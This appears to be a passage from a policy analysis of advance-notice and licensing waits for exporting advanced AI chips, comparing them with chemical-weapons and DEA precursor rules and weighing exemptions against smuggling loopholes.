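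max(0, filing day + waiting period − planned departure day).

In the example sale, the wait causes no delay if the seller files at signing, even if the wait is 30 days. If the seller files on day 20 under a 25-day wait, the servers leave 15 days late. At $3 an hour, that delay costs $0.88 million if the servers are already in crates.

If the seller keeps the servers in its racks and rents them out during the 15-day wait, no chips are idle. The buyer's data centre stands empty, but the seller earns the rent that the buyer would have earned, and the two can settle the difference in their contract. New machines in a warehouse earn no rent, so waiting costs most when a dealer sells from stock.

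A ten-day delay costs $576 per GPU at $3 an hour. Suppose again that 1 million controlled chips are abroad and that owners sell or move each one every three years. If every chip sold or moved sat idle for the full ten days, owners would lose about $192 million a year. If nine in ten owners filed early enough to avoid any delay, the loss would fall to $19 million, still about eight times the cost of the 12 reviewers.

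### Approval without a date

Under prior approval, the seller can't calculate the last term of the formula. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* says that BIS reportedly took 38 days to respond to a licence application in 2023. Officials told Reuters that by August 2025 the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years and was holding up hundreds of thousands of GPUs for China.

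The delays continued a year later. According to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), a licence should take no more than 90 days under BIS's own policies, but the head of the US-China Business Council, a trade group, said some cases had waited more than a year. In the group's August survey of 31 American firms selling to China, 95 percent reported delays, though some firms probably skipped the question, since 95 percent of 31 isn't a whole number. One current and two former BIS employees said the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, personally screened every application for fear of a wrong decision. If so, hiring more reviewers would do little to shorten the wait.

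| Length of wait | Cost if 1,024 GPUs sit idle throughout, at $3 an hour |
|---|---|
| 10 days, as in the example | $0.59 million |
| 25 days, as under License Exception NAC | $1.47 million |
| 38 days, the reported response time in 2023 | $2.24 million |
| 90 days, BIS's own limit | $5.31 million |
| 365 days, which some cases exceeded in 2026 | $21.5 million |

A long delay usually loses the seller the sale, because a sensible seller would find another customer rather than leave servers in boxes for a year. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary by Imran Khalid for Foreign Policy In Focus, reports from the same survey that 82 percent of the delayed firms knew of a Chinese or other non-American supplier ready to take the order. The figure is weak evidence about AI chips, because the firms want faster licences and sell many kinds of goods. Still, a buyer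 who knows the answer will come in ten days has much less reason to look elsewhere than one with no date.

More chip sales now require an open-ended wait for a licence. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the buyer in the example sale were in Malaysia, the seller would need one. Members of both parties objected to proposed cuts in BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Cuts would probably slow licensing further.

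### Transfers that cannot wait

Some owners can't file early because they don't know in advance that they will have to move a chip.

When a server fails, its owner wants a replacement within a day or two. One idle eight-GPU server costs its owner only about $460 a day at $3 an hour. But a large training run can spread its work over all 128 servers, and if the operator has no spare, one failure may stop the rest and cost about $59,000 a day.

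A flood, fire or war can force an owner to move servers immediately. An owner who had to wait could lose the machines, worth $35.8 million at the assumed price, as well as ten days' rent.

The case for exempting insolvent sellers is less clear. The administrator of a bankrupt cloud company may have an offer that expires within days and a landlord who wants the building back. But the administrator can keep renting out the servers while the power is still on, and a formal sale often takes long enough to fit a ten-day notice. The administrator needs an exemption only if the building is about to close or the buyer won't wait.

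### Why shellfish laboratories got an exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both governments to notify its secretariat at least 30 days before one sends the other a Schedule 1 chemical, the treaty's most tightly controlled class. One of these chemicals is saxitoxin, a poison that plankton produce and shellfish accumulate. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it to calibrate the tests that show whether shellfish are safe to eat.

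In September 1998 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, invited scientists to explain how the notice requirement was affecting their work. OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) records that suppliers had once delivered within days but could now take up to six or eight weeks, well over the 30 days in the rule. Laboratories couldn't reliably order a month before they needed more saxitoxin, because nobody could predict the plankton blooms known as red tides.

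Thirteen scientists signed a statement saying that the notice period put lives at risk. They said transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent needs in research and health. One supplier shipped saxitoxin in units of 360 micrograms, so 13 units would fit within that limit. The OPCW noted that the amounts needed for shellfish monitoring were far below a single lethal dose.

The treaty change took effect on 31 October 1999, according to OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). Governments must still give notice of transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, but they may now do so as late as the time of transfer. The change gave scientists less than they had asked for, because transfers purely for research still require 30 days' notice.

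American companies must notify their own government sooner. According to BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*, they must file three days before a small medical transfer of saxitoxin and 45 days before other Schedule 1 transfers, presumably so that BIS has time to pass the notice on. A chip rule that involved a treaty or several agencies would need similar extra time, and sellers would have to wait longer.

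### Regular customers for drug-making chemicals

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) requires 15 days' notice before a company exports chemicals used to make illegal drugs. According to FindLaw, the 15 days start when the exporter files a complete declaration, even if DEA takes a few days to assign a transaction number. But the exporter can't request release of the chemical without that number, so a delay at DEA can still lengthen the wait.

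DEA can waive the 15-day wait when the exporter has an established relationship with a foreign customer. Under 21 C.F.R. § 1313.05, the exporter proves the relationship by supplying the customer's address, a contact person, the nature of the customer's business and, if known, what the customer uses the chemical for. The exporter must also state how long the two have done business and how many transactions they had in the past 12 months.

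When the system began in 1989, exporters had until 31 August to list their existing customers. Those customers gained regular status by 31 October unless DEA objected in writing, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Waiver of 15-day advance notice for chemical exporters*. A new customer is considered for regular status when an exporter first names it in a declaration. The Code's *Waiver of 15-day advance notice for regular importers* similarly grants importers regular status 30 days after DEA receives the application, unless DEA objects. In effect, DEA requires the wait at the start of a relationship and waives it for later shipments.

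DEA can refuse the status to a new customer or withdraw it from an existing one, but it must give the exporter written reasons, according to FindLaw's *Waiver of 15–day advance notice for chemical exporters*. For importers, the Code of Federal Regulations lets DEA withdraw the status at any time on the grounds that the chemical "may be diverted" to illegal drug production, without proving that any has been. Regular importers still file the declaration for each shipment, so DEA has a record.

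An importer that qualifies for an exemption from the wait for any one of three solvents (acetone, toluene and 2-butanone) qualifies for all three. A similar rule for chips would be risky because it would let a company that had bought a few old A100s order a thousand B200s without a wait.

### Small quantities

The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have allowed each final recipient up to 26.9 million points of total processing performance per calendar year, in any number of shipments (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) equates 12 million points with about 750 H100s, so the exception would have covered about 1,680 H100s per recipient each year, more than the whole example sale. BIS removed the exception in November 2026 (Holland & Knight,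 *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

The exception's limit applied to each recipient's total purchases, so a buyer couldn't exceed it by ordering from several sellers. But the allowance reset every 1 January, so a smuggler could have bought 1,680 GPUs in December and another 1,680 in January. Applying the limit to any 12 consecutive months would prevent this.

Splitting an order among several buyers is harder to prevent. Suppose a rule exempts up to eight servers per buyer in any 12 months. A smuggler would need 16 shell companies to buy 128 servers without a wait. Grunewald and Fist suggest that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, the 16 companies would cost $80,000, less than 1% of the $10 million profit assumed earlier.

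Officials could instead add up everything delivered to the same building, so that 16 companies at one address would share one allowance. BIS already counts computing power across linked sites in its November rule on remote access, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A smuggler could still spread the deliveries over 16 buildings, since many offices have room for eight servers. The allowance should therefore be very small, perhaps one or two servers per building, which is enough for a university laboratory. As with saxitoxin, the buyer should still give notice, so that officials can spot many small orders that share a director or telephone number.

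### Known parties

BIS has already exempted some companies it considers safer. Under the November rule, a recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if someone files monthly reports. National Law Review says each report is due by the first business day of the next month. That is about 16 days after the transfer on average, sooner than the 45 days in the CNAS draft. The report must list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. It doesn't have to include serial numbers, so officials couldn't use these reports to track individual servers.

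Having an American headquarters is also weak evidence that a company is honest. Alan Hsu's company was in Texas, and a similar company could open a Malaysian branch. For the United Arab Emirates, the same rule instead exempts transactions in which every party is on a pre-approved list, according to Holland & Knight. That is closer to DEA's system, because officials decide which companies qualify.

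Approval can also go to the wrong buyers. A rule based only on past purchases would probably have let Megaspeed skip the wait, since it was a major Nvidia customer before it was accused of diverting chips. A patient smuggler could place a few legitimate orders to earn the exemption and then divert a large one.

A limit on growth would make that slower. The rule could waive the wait only for orders up to twice the largest delivery that an officer had confirmed on site. A buyer that started with eight confirmed servers would then have to install 16, 32 and 64, and pass a visit each time, before it could order 128 without a wait. A genuine operator that needed to grow faster could file early and wait the ten days.

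The status should lapse when a company changes hands, or smugglers would buy companies that have it. Officials would also have to confirm orders with the approved company, because others may use its name. Foreign buyers did this with the numbers of exporters approved to file after departure. Officials could still end the wait early for buyers without the status once they were satisfied, as the merger agencies do.

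### Moves within one owner's sites

A cloud company that moves servers between its own data centres remains responsible for them, so officials gain little from making it wait. A report within five days of the move would keep the register current. But the exemption would need to define "own", because cloud companies often rent space in other people's buildings. Otherwise, a shell company could lease a room near a port, call it a new site and move the servers there without advance notice.

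The exemption should therefore cover only sites that the owner registered before the move, in the same country or in countries for which no licence is needed. Registering a site would take one filing and one wait, after which the owner could move servers there as often as it liked. The owner should also report servers that stop partway, such as those stored in a warehouse for a month, because some could easily go missing during the stop.

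### Emergencies and failed servers

An owner facing a flood should be able to move the chips first and report the new address and serial numbers by the next business day. A smuggler could fake an emergency to get a day's head start, but officials could discourage this by visiting the new address after every such move. These moves ought to be rare, and BIS completed 1,786 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. But that figure covers all controlled goods, so officers would have to fit these visits in among their other checks.

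The rule could also limit where the servers can go. An owner escaping a flood rarely needs to send them abroad, and one who does could use a registered site. An administrator selling a bankrupt company's servers could skip the wait if the buyer already had regular-customer status. Without that condition, a smuggler could put one of its shell companies into insolvency and sell the servers to another.

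Replacements for failed servers need a different safeguard, because the owner receives a working machine and may still have the old one. An owner of 128 servers who falsely reported a 5 percent annual failure rate could collect six extra machines a year, with 48 GPUs in total, and sell the supposedly broken ones. The supplier should record both serial numbers and get the failed unit back, or proof of its destruction, within 30 days. It should also check returned units for missing GPUs, because an owner could send back an empty case.
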